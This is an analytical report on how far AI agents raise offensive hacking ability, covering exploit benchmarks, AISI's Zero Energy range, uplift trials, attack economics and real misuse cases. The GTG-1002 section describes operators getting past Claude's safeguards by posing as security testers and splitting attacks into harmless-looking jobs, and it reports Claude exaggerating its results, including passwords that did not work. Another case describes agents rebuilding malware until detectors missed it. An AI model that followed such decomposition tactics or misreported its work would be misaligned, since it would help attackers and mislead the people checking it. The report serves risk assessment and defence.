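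One exploit by Mythos Preview is especially hard to attribute to memory. It successfully uses an approach that Lee and the person who wrote the original exploit had discussed privately and rejected as too complicated to work reliably. The model may have encountered each technique before, but it is unlikely to have encountered this combination, because the people who knew the flaw best had decided not to use it.

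Wang and colleagues describe another example, in which GPT-5.4 received a five-line script that triggered a V8 flaw revealed in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The script crashed only a developer version of V8. On the ordinary version it produced a harmless error message, so the agent first had to find out whether the flaw was dangerous. It discovered that a different kind of object would make V8 read memory it shouldn't, and gradually turned this into control of the program. The exploit was 229 lines long and took 71 minutes and $15.80 to produce.

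GPT-5.4's exploit stopped working when the researchers turned the defences back on. That limits its practical use, but it is still evidence that a model can write an exploit it has never seen. Exploits for some of the kernel flaws in ExploitGym are weaker evidence, because those flaws come from a Google programme that publishes full exploits and explanations. The judge checked the logs for copied exploits, but an exploit that a model recalls from training may leave no sign there.

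Zero-days are the strictest test because there is no patch to study. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify these flaws. Irregular has withheld the details while the maintainers prepare fixes, so other researchers can't yet check the results.

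### Breaking into Zero Energy

Heelan doubted that success at writing exploits would be much evidence about the later stages of an attack, when the attacker has to move through a network. Zero Energy, the simulated network that AISI described in December 2026, covers some of those stages. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

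The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research and has separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research systems. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, each agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many attack programs, and had no login details for the company's domains. The agent's goal was to obtain the scrambled password of the research domain's main administrator, which would give it control of the research systems.

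GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI had turned the internet off, so the agents could not look up techniques or download tools during the test.

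| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

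Besides running the software on the Kali machine, the agents proposed explanations for how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test those explanations, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It is also hard to explain as copying, because no solution to Zero Energy had been published. The agents probably drew on a great deal of public research about Windows networks, as a human tester would, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the same starting machine and could not get the same result.

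Both models succeeded in every run, so they were reliable on this network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, which means, at 95% confidence, that its true success rate there is at least about 78%. But all 12 runs were on one network, so they are much weaker evidence of how many others it could break into.

A fault in the range also made the task easier than AISI had intended. The network's router let the agents disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do from inside a network, but not of whether they could have got in. In the next version, AISI plans to test agents starting inside and outside the network separately.

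AISI also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because of a technical problem with the simulation. The network had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on. A real network could be harder or easier to attack, because cloud services add both protections and possible mistakes, and real companies have old systems and careless users that Zero Energy lacked.

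The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the agents out. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough for a security team to notice failed experiments and isolate a machine. Zero Energy shows that agents can carry out the later stages of an attack by trial and error, but not that they could do so with defenders watching.

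In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly warns that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But many organisations have neither strong defences nor such a team. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

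AISI also tested the models with their safeguards disabled, which most attackers can't do with a commercial model. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's normal filters and used their standard prompt, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and the filters stopped 88% of its attempts before it used any tools. They did not test the filters against someone trying to get around them. An attacker can avoid a company's filters by running an open-weight model. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading commercial ones.

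## Do the tools let unskilled people do what they could not do before?

The tools probably do let unskilled people hack targets they could not hack before, at least targets that nobody is defending. In 2026, RAND researchers gave an agent a set of hacking challenges, and it solved them all, including the hardest ones, which nearly everyone who tried them with a 2025 chatbot had failed. But the researchers ran the agent themselves and recruited no novices, so we have to infer what an unskilled person could do with it.

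### Testing people instead of agents

A human uplift trial measures how much AI helps people do tasks. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give both groups the same tasks and time, and let only one group use AI. The other group can still use ordinary web search.

An agent's own score on the same tasks doesn't measure uplift. An agent that solves 80% of the tasks adds little to what people can do if they already solve 70% with a search engine, but it adds a great deal if they solve none.

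People using a language model can also do worse than the model would alone, because they have to decide what to ask, judge whether the answer is right and act on it, and they can make mistakes at each stage. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

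A person can also help an agent by spotting and correcting its mistakes. AISI thought human steering might have improved the agent's results on its Zero Energy network, but Help Net Security points out that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a small trial that Meta ran with its Llama 3 405B model and 62 volunteers, all Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security. The other half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise, so even the "novices" knew more about computers than most people.

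In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge without the model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model as a chatbot. They had internet access both times. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges on the target.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase of a challenge, with or without the model.

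Everyone worked without the model first, so volunteers could apply what they had learned to the second challenge, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. But some volunteers ran short of time because the second hour overlapped with their meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, which would make the benefit look smaller. Wan and colleagues say that the trial could detect only large effects.

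The model was also bad at hacking. When the researchers let Llama 3 models run commands against a Windows server, none of the 85 runs succeeded in exploiting it. A novice who followed the model's advice perfectly would probably have failed too. The trial therefore shows what a 2024 chatbot could add, but it is weak evidence about current models.

### RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots

RAND's first study was larger and randomised. Aguirre and colleagues ran it for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, and half of the 157 participants could use AI. Some participants were novices and others were technical users, including people with some cybersecurity background. The models were the leading chatbots of August 2025 or slightly older: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

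Participants had eight hours to work on the challenges, three complete attack chains covering network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical users. The speed differences were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences in completion.

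A result that is not significant can still be consistent with a large effect. If half the participants were novices, about 40 novices had AI and 40 did not. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is as much as 22 points, so an observed gain of 18 points could reflect a true gain of 40 points or none at all. The near-universal failure on the harder chains is more informative. It shows that the chatbots did not get people through them, but not whether they helped slightly or not at all.

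AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, but did not make them better at every later step. However, half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

The speed figures include only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, their times would make the AI group look slower. The true benefit could be larger or smaller than 2.2 times.

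### The same challenges with Claude Code

RAND tried the challenges again with newer models available as of April 2026. Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each challenge in less than an hour, and model usage for all of them cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process stopped responding.

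Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no security expertise could now solve all of these challenges if they can install Claude Code. They did not test this on anyone, but the inference is reasonable. The agent needs no help after the prompt, so a novice who typed the same prompt should get about the same result.

The inference is weaker for someone who interferes with the program or can't tell whether it has stalled or is just slow. RAND's researchers also knew that each challenge had a solution and what a solution looked like. Installing the program may be another obstacle, although Sperisen and colleagues note that a chatbot can help.

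In one run, an agent found that a different model had already made progress on the target and built on that work, which saved time and money. A real attacker could do the same on a machine that someone else had partly broken into, but the result overstates how quickly the agent could have solved the challenge from scratch.

### Was it the tools?

RAND changed the models, the tools and the amount of human involvement at the same time. Separating the effect of newer models from the effect of running them as agents would require testing both older and newer models, each with and without running them as agents. The two studies cover only two of these four combinations.

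| | Used as a chatbot | Run as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody completed the harder challenges | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Solved every challenge, with researchers in charge |

Newer models would probably have done better even without new tools. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the same two simulated networks. With the same computing budget, each generation did better than the one before. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no particular skill to do it.

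Those were all agents, so they don't show whether a newer chatbot would help a novice, but a laboratory trial in biology offers a hint. The trial found no uplift for novices from mid-2025 models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong method for joining pieces of DNA, where a 2026 model gave the right answer. RAND's participants may have had the same problem.

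There is also evidence that the tools matter. With the same model, Co-RedTeam lost most of its score on Cybench when researchers stopped it from running code. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on attacking a network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, scoring 13 against 80 for Claude Mythos. Booz Allen then paired Sonnet 5 with inexpensive attack software, and the result undercut its own ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

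Participants in the RAND trial were more likely held back by not knowing which errors mattered, or by models that couldn't use the errors well enough, than by slow typing. Even if they had to paste every error back by hand, the eight-hour limit would allow almost half an hour for each of the 17 or so rounds that Co-RedTeam needed with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent reads everything itself, so the user doesn't have to know which errors matter, and a stronger model makes better use of them.

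Both changes probably mattered, and each may have made the other more useful, since stronger models gained more from feedback in the Co-RedTeam study. If the same is true here, the tools don't account for a fixed share of the improvement.

RAND could test one missing combination without recruiting anyone, by running an older model, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, as an agent on the same challenges with the same prompts. If the older models solved the hard chains, this would show that the 2025 participants could have succeeded with the models they already had. If the older models failed, the newer ones were necessary.

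The other cell needs people. Researchers would assign new novices at random to one of four groups:

- web search and free attack software, but no AI
- Opus 4.6 as a chatbot, with the person running any code
- Opus 4.6 as an agent that waits for the person to approve each command
- Opus 4.6 as an agent that works alone

All four groups would get the same challenges and eight hours, and the agent groups would have to install the software themselves. Comparing the second and third groups would show the value of letting the model run code and read the output directly, and comparing the third and fourth would show the value of autonomy. Extra groups whose agents had no live search would show what search adds.

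This trial could be fairly small if RAND is right about the size of the effect. If one in ten novices completed a hard chain with a chatbot and eight in ten did so with an agent, 15 people per group would almost certainly be enough to detect the difference. The trial would need about 110 people per group to have even an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 48%, an 18-point gain like the one in the first trial.

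### What Forescout changed between 2025 and 2026

The security company Forescout made a similar comparison, with its own researchers acting as an opportunistic attacker somewhat familiar with the work. Both studies used two tasks on finding a flaw in a short piece of code and two on writing an exploit for a small program.

In the first study, between February and April 2025, Forescout used the models as chatbots. On the exploit-writing tasks, a researcher ran the code, interpreted the errors and steered the model away from bad ideas. In one case, the researcher stopped models from trying a technique that could not work on the target program, which a novice would not have known. Some exploits took several attempts over several hours.

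In Forescout's tests, the models' failure rates were 48% and 55% on the two flaw-finding tasks, and 66% and 93% on the two exploit-writing tasks. These percentages are consistent with a total of 44 models, the number Forescout was able to test. It could not properly test another 12 from criminal forums and similar sources, some of which their sellers had abandoned. The 93% includes 29 models that never attempted the harder exploit because they failed the simpler one. Of the 15 that passed the simpler task, three wrote the harder exploit.

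A year later, Forescout ran eight models as agents with a shell and analysis tools. All eight found both flaws, four wrote the simpler exploit and two wrote the harder one. The report contrasts this with the 55% and 93% failure rates from 2025. But the eight models were updated versions of the best performers and others that had done well on benchmarks. The 2025 figures cover a wider range, from leading commercial models to small free ones.

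Comparing models from the same three companies gives a different picture.

| Developer | 2025, with a researcher's help | 2026, as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.7: simpler exploit only | Opus 4.6: both exploits |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: both exploits | Gemini 3 Pro: simpler exploit only |
| OpenAI | o3-mini-high: both exploits | GPT-5.3-Codex: refused both |

Anthropic's and Google's models wrote three of four exploits in both 2025 and 2026, but they had a researcher's help only in 2025. The change matters far more to a novice than to an expert, who could have provided that help. Open-weight models improved more. None of the 16 tested in 2025 wrote even the simpler exploit, but in 2026 Kimi K2.5 wrote both and GLM-5 wrote one.

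Google's result shows that autonomy can make a model less successful. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes made a small mistake in a command, kept trying to fix it and abandoned its original plan. Forescout suspects that a researcher's guidance had kept the older model on task. An expert might therefore do better by supervising such an agent, but a novice would not know when to step in.

Forescout also asked the eight models to find a serious flaw in an old version of OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Each model made five attempts. Five of the 40 attempts succeeded, and 28 ended in a false alarm. Opus 4.6 found a flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed, but two of its five reports were wrong. Kimi K2.5 was wrong every time, although it had written both exploits in the earlier tasks.

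An expert can often dismiss a false alarm by looking at the code, but a novice may waste days on it. An agent that can run code can do some of this checking. In a later search of the newest version of OpenNDS, Forescout gave a second agent a running copy of the program and a list of six suspected flaws. The agent tried to trigger them and rejected four. The other two were real and previously unknown. This shows how tools can replace an expert's judgement, but Forescout's researchers designed the procedure, and a novice might not think to use the tools this way.

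### Access for novices, time for experts

The same AI agent can let a novice complete an attack that they could not have completed otherwise, while mostly saving time for an expert who would have succeeded anyway. These two kinds of uplift need different measurements, because a success rate can't show that an expert finished in an hour instead of a day.

Some evidence comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges held by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. The analysis covered 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the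 top 5% of teams. In that top group, the AI teams were also several times faster, but among all teams that solved at least one challenge, they were slightly slower.

We would expect this pattern if AI let weaker teams solve challenges they couldn't solve before and saved stronger teams time. But a shrinking ratio doesn't prove that AI helps experts less, because a team that already solves half of the challenges can at most double its score.

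The teams also chose whether to use AI, and people who can connect an agent to a contest may be better hackers, or more determined, than those who can't. In later benchmark data from Hack The Box, 68% of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, although agents made up 2.7% of registered accounts. The company says its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better", according to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026). The best human team solved all 36 challenges without an agent, while the best AI team solved 32.

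Expertise still helps when people use agents for ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People usually decided what to do and Claude decided how to do it, and the more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Expertise may matter less in hacking when the goal is as simple as taking over one machine, since a novice can state that goal as clearly as an expert. Choosing a worthwhile target, or deciding what to do after the first attempt fails, takes more knowledge.

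Evidence from real offenders is mixed. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* cites researchers who found that coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled, because using them well still took considerable knowledge. In a 2026 analysis of people who had misused its models, Anthropic found that the most technically sophisticated were no longer the only ones able to carry out every stage of an attack. It also found that the risk a person posed did not depend on whether they used an agent platform such as Claude Code or reached the model another way.

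The lack of a difference between platforms in Anthropic's data doesn't mean that code execution had no effect. The people in the data had chosen their own platforms, and a skilled attacker can connect a model to a shell without Claude Code. Anthropic also couldn't observe what the same people would have managed with a search engine and free attack software.

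## How cheap were these skills already, and what do attackers use the tools for?

Attackers could get exploits, scanners and attack software for free long before language models existed. But someone still had to adapt that software to each target and keep working when an attack failed, so attackers had to learn the skills or pay someone who had them. Agents now do part of that work for a few dollars. In the real attacks investigators have described, agents mostly helped attackers use known techniques faster and against more victims, while people still chose the targets.

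### What attackers already had

Nmap, a free program that finds machines and services on a network, came out in 1997, and Metasploit in 2003. The table lists what such tools provided and what attackers still had to do themselves.

| Earlier means | What it supplied | What the attacker still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public exploit collections | code that demonstrates an attack on a known flaw | make the code work on a particular target |
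| Scanners and search engines for connected devices | a list of machines and the flaws they may have | work out which results are real |
| Attack frameworks | tested exploits that need only a few settings | handle any flaw or setup that the framework doesn't cover |
| Tutorials and courses | explanations of the techniques | practise, often for years |
| Hired hackers | skill and judgement | pay them and trust them |

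An agent adds little when the free software works as it comes, as sqlmap did in CVE-Bench.

The expensive part was a skilled person's time. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that a shortage of talent used to limit advanced attacks, and that models now make some of this work cheaper, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The leading models scored near zero on Irregular's hardest private exercises until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. At that point they still tended to lose track of the plan during long attacks. The Zero Energy results suggest that this weakness has since shrunk, at least on a network with no active defenders.

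Skilled work can be priced in a few ways. Fang and colleagues assumed $50 an hour for a security expert. Companies also pay "bounties" to people who report flaws in their systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted.

Hacking experience takes much longer to acquire than software. AISI sorts its hacking exercises by the experience a person would typically need to solve them, from "apprentice" (one to three years) to "expert" (more than ten). It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour.

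### What an attempt costs now

Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested several of them on two simulated company networks in autumn 2026. In the first, the model had to break into a company through its public website. In the second, it had to break into one company and use that access to reach another. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, summarised the results from an article in WIRED.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, in a version available only to approved customers, achieved about 81% of the objectives and cost between $17 and $46 per attempt. DeepSeek's open-weight model achieved 73% for about $2 to $3 per attempt. In the harder scenario, GPT-6 Sol achieved 27 of the 31 objectives and DeepSeek's model achieved 21. If the overall percentages weight both scenarios equally, DeepSeek's model was slightly ahead in the easier one, with about 78% against 75%.

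Other tests have found similar price differences. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and commercial models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the security company A Security tested models on web applications with planted flaws.

| Test | What the price covers | Open-weight models | Commercial models |
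|---|---|---|---|
| Vals | one attempt on a simulated network | DeepSeek: $2–3 | GPT-6 Sol: $17–46 |
| AISI | one run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19; GLM-5.2: $46 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: $85 |
| AISI | one exercise that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 |
| AISI | one exercise that both models always solved | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
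| A Security | one confirmed flaw | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: $0.81; GLM 5.3: $10.49 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: $9.54; GPT-5.6 Sol: $31.85 |

The cheapest runs sometimes achieve less. In its $1.19 run on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. AISI's prices per exercise cover only exercises that both models solved every time, which were probably the easier ones. A Security's figures leave out the cost of finding leads for the agents to investigate, so a full scan would cost more.

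Even so, running these agents costs little compared with a day of expert work. RAND's agent solved all of its challenges for less than $20, and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168.

### From price per attempt to cost per success

An attacker who keeps trying until something works cares about the cost per success:

cost per success = price per attempt / probability of success

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success. Vals's percentages don't belong in it because they are shares of objectives achieved, and an agent that achieves 21 of 31 may have stolen nothing.

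Suppose instead that the cheap model completes the whole attack in 10% of attempts, at $2.50 per attempt, and the expensive one in 40%, at $30 per attempt. Each success then costs an average of $25 with the cheap model and $75 with the expensive one. The success rates are invented, but the prices are close to those in Vals's test.

This leaves out the person who has to check the results. If someone spends 15 minutes on every attempt, at $50 an hour, each attempt costs another $12.50:

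- cheap model: ($2.50 + $12.50) / 0.10 = $150
- expensive model: ($30 + $12.50) / 0.40 = about $106

The expensive model is now the better buy. In this example, the cheap model is worth using only if checking takes less than eight minutes per attempt. Automatic checking removes this labor cost, which is another reason exploit writing suits agents well. When a person has to check whether a stolen password works or a suspected flaw is real, a model that raises many false alarms can be expensive to use, however low its price.

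*Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 comparison of security agents, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks in a hard version of Cybench, at $1.16 per solved task. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% within the first $0.80 of spending and 86.4% with the full $2.10 available.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 9.4% of attempts in the same test, but it refused the other 90.6%, so it succeeded every time it didn't refuse. The cost would be very different for an attacker who got past the refusals.

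### What a larger budget buys

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, measured how a model's token budget affects the length of the hacking tasks it can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The study used 291 hacking tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million.

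The larger token budget may not explain all of the improvement. According to an unofficial summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus re-ran the tasks the model had failed, so those tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens. If attempts are independent, a model with a 29% chance of solving a task has a 50% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts, so repetition alone would have lengthened the horizon somewhat. This matters for measuring the model but not for an attacker, who can also pay for second attempts.

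AISI's own exercises also show that a token limit can make models seem much less capable than they are. When AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates rose so high that it could no longer calculate a horizon.

At the rate AISI gives for Claude Opus 4.6, ten million tokens would cost about $8.50, or $17 per success if half of the attempts succeed. An expert working for 10.5 hours at $50 an hour would cost $525, about thirty times as much. This comparison is rough because Lyptus tested a different model and token prices vary with how an agent uses them, but these details are unlikely to eliminate the difference.

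The comparison is fair only for tasks like those in the tests, which have a definite solution. An expert hired for 10.5 hours can also decide that the target isn't worth attacking.

### What attackers ask for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious hacking. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

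Four in five attackers used Claude Code, so most of them had code execution. But a text-only model can also write malware, and the analysis doesn't show how much worse the results would have been if Claude couldn't run it.

The attackers asked for more as the year went on. Anthropic rated 33% of them as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. The rating is Anthropic's own, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and those accounts may not be typical.

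### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group connected Claude Code to a set of hacking tools and directed it at roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

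The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Claude examined the target, looked for a flaw, wrote an exploit and tested it. A person reviewed the findings before the exploit was used on the target. In Anthropic's example, getting into a network took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

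Code execution was essential to this arrangement. At its busiest, the system made several requests per second, far more than a person could have typed. The role of search is less clear. Claude used a browser to examine the targets, and Anthropic's example includes a step for researching exploitation techniques, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude found a published exploit this way.

The techniques seem to have been mostly old ones. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available tools such as network scanners and password crackers, and its own software mainly connected these tools to Claude. A skilled team could have run the tools by hand, but would have needed many more hours to cover 30 targets.

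Claude also made the operators' work harder by exaggerating its results. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and some of the discoveries it presented as important were already public. The operators had to check everything it reported, and that checking is the labour cost in the earlier calculation.

### Stolen keys and rebuilt malware

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, carried out several of them. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. He used a free scanning program and ten rented servers. Ordinary scripts can do this without AI, so the number of apps doesn't show how much AI helped him.

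Other affiliates depended more on agents. After breaking into a software provider, one copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, the attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Much of this work depended on how each victim had set up its systems, which general-purpose attack software doesn't handle well.

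A separate case involved a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The operator's agents checked whether security products detected the malware. If any did, the agents changed the malware, rebuilt it and checked again until none did. Researchers use the same loop to test exploits, but here the security product provides the automatic check. Attackers have always modified malware to avoid detection, but someone used to have to spend time on it whenever defenders caught up. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", the loop could let attackers get around new detections faster than defenders produce them.

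The report also covers exploit writing, and CyberScoop mentions a case involving "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". But Anthropic considers the danger of mass-produced exploits less pronounced than attackers' gain in speed and reach across the other stages of an attack.

The clearest example of attackers using live search comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who gave instructions over Telegram to an agent running on DeepSeek. The agent used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find targets and their vulnerabilities. It also obtained exploit tools and started attacks without human help.

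However, the confirmed damage came from attacks the hacker carried out manually. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) credits the AI-driven attacks with enabling rapid exploitation and data theft. Unit 42's account supports a narrower conclusion, that search and free exploit tools let the agent start attacks but did not make it as effective as the person using it.

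### Can anyone check these reports?

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model the attackers used and recommends AI for defence. The National (2026) quotes one social media user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them without asking questions.

The complaint is fair for much of the GTG-1002 report. It names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could look for. Readers have to trust Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The September 2026 report is easier to check because it names the Russian operator's malware and has a section for technical traces. Microsoft had also described the method the operator used to attack hotel Wi-Fi users in a separate July report. This supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but not its account of how much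 Claude contributed.

Anthropic believes that attackers probably use other leading models in the same way, but it can observe only what happens on its own service. Its case studies are also unrepresentative, because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Researchers who collect malware from real attacks are less impressed. In GuidePoint Security's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker, a consultant at the company, said in June 2026 that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware programs found so far were not very good. Both accounts could be true. Researchers may see more of the poor malware because it is easier to catch, while Anthropic selects its most striking cases.

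A bigger problem is that nobody observed the same attackers working without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic notes that criminals searched the internet for ways into networks before AI. Anthropic also says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

### Is it harmless to make a known attack cheaper?

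An agent that repeats a public attack adds little danger when one exploit works unchanged on every vulnerable machine, because a short script can then attack thousands of them.

In many known attacks, the exploit needs small changes for each target, or the attacker has to understand an unusual network before using a stolen password. These attacks used to require a person's attention for every victim, which protected many organisations that had not installed their updates. An agent weakens that protection by doing this work itself, even if it invents no new attacks.

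Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive a fix every seven days, and an attacker begins d days after the fix comes out. The attacker tries m machines a day, chosen at random from those that were originally vulnerable, and succeeds on a share s of those still unpatched. If there are plenty of targets, the expected number of victims is

m × s × 10.1 × 2^(−d/7)

The 10.1 is the average number of days a machine stays vulnerable, or 7 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. A skilled person who needs two weeks to prepare, tries four machines a day and succeeds half the time compromises about 5 machines. An agent that starts after one day, tries 400 machines a day and succeeds on 10% compromises about 366.

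These numbers are invented, but they show where the harm comes from. The agent is one-fifth as likely to succeed on any one machine, but it more than makes up for this by making a hundred times as many attempts. Starting earlier adds another factor of 3.6. That last factor depends on how quickly an attacker can prepare, and Claude Mythos Preview needed only hours to turn some patches into exploits.

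Lower costs also make more victims worth attacking. If an attempt costs $500 and works half of the time, a criminal loses money on average by attacking anyone who would pay less than $1,000. If an attempt costs $5 and works 10% of the time, the break-even payment is $50. Small businesses that were not worth an expert's time then become possible targets.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several advantages that make cheap attempts more useful to attackers. Attackers need only one success, and they choose whom to attack and when. But the paper also notes that defenders can observe their own networks and greatly outnumber attackers. Four hundred attempts a day are much easier to notice than four, so defenders may detect the attack and warn each other. The calculation ignores this, and it would exaggerate the harm if the first few failures led everyone else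 to install the fix.

Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, points out that the low price of these agents also helps companies test and protect their own systems. On the personal blog jyn, *a year to fix security* credits AI developers with helping organisations find and fix flaws, but warns that attackers can now run attacks "in a for loop", meaning automatically and repeatedly. Even if a company finds a flaw for a few dollars, it still has to install the fix on every affected machine, because an attacker needs to find only one that it missed.

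## Would withholding search and code execution reduce misuse?

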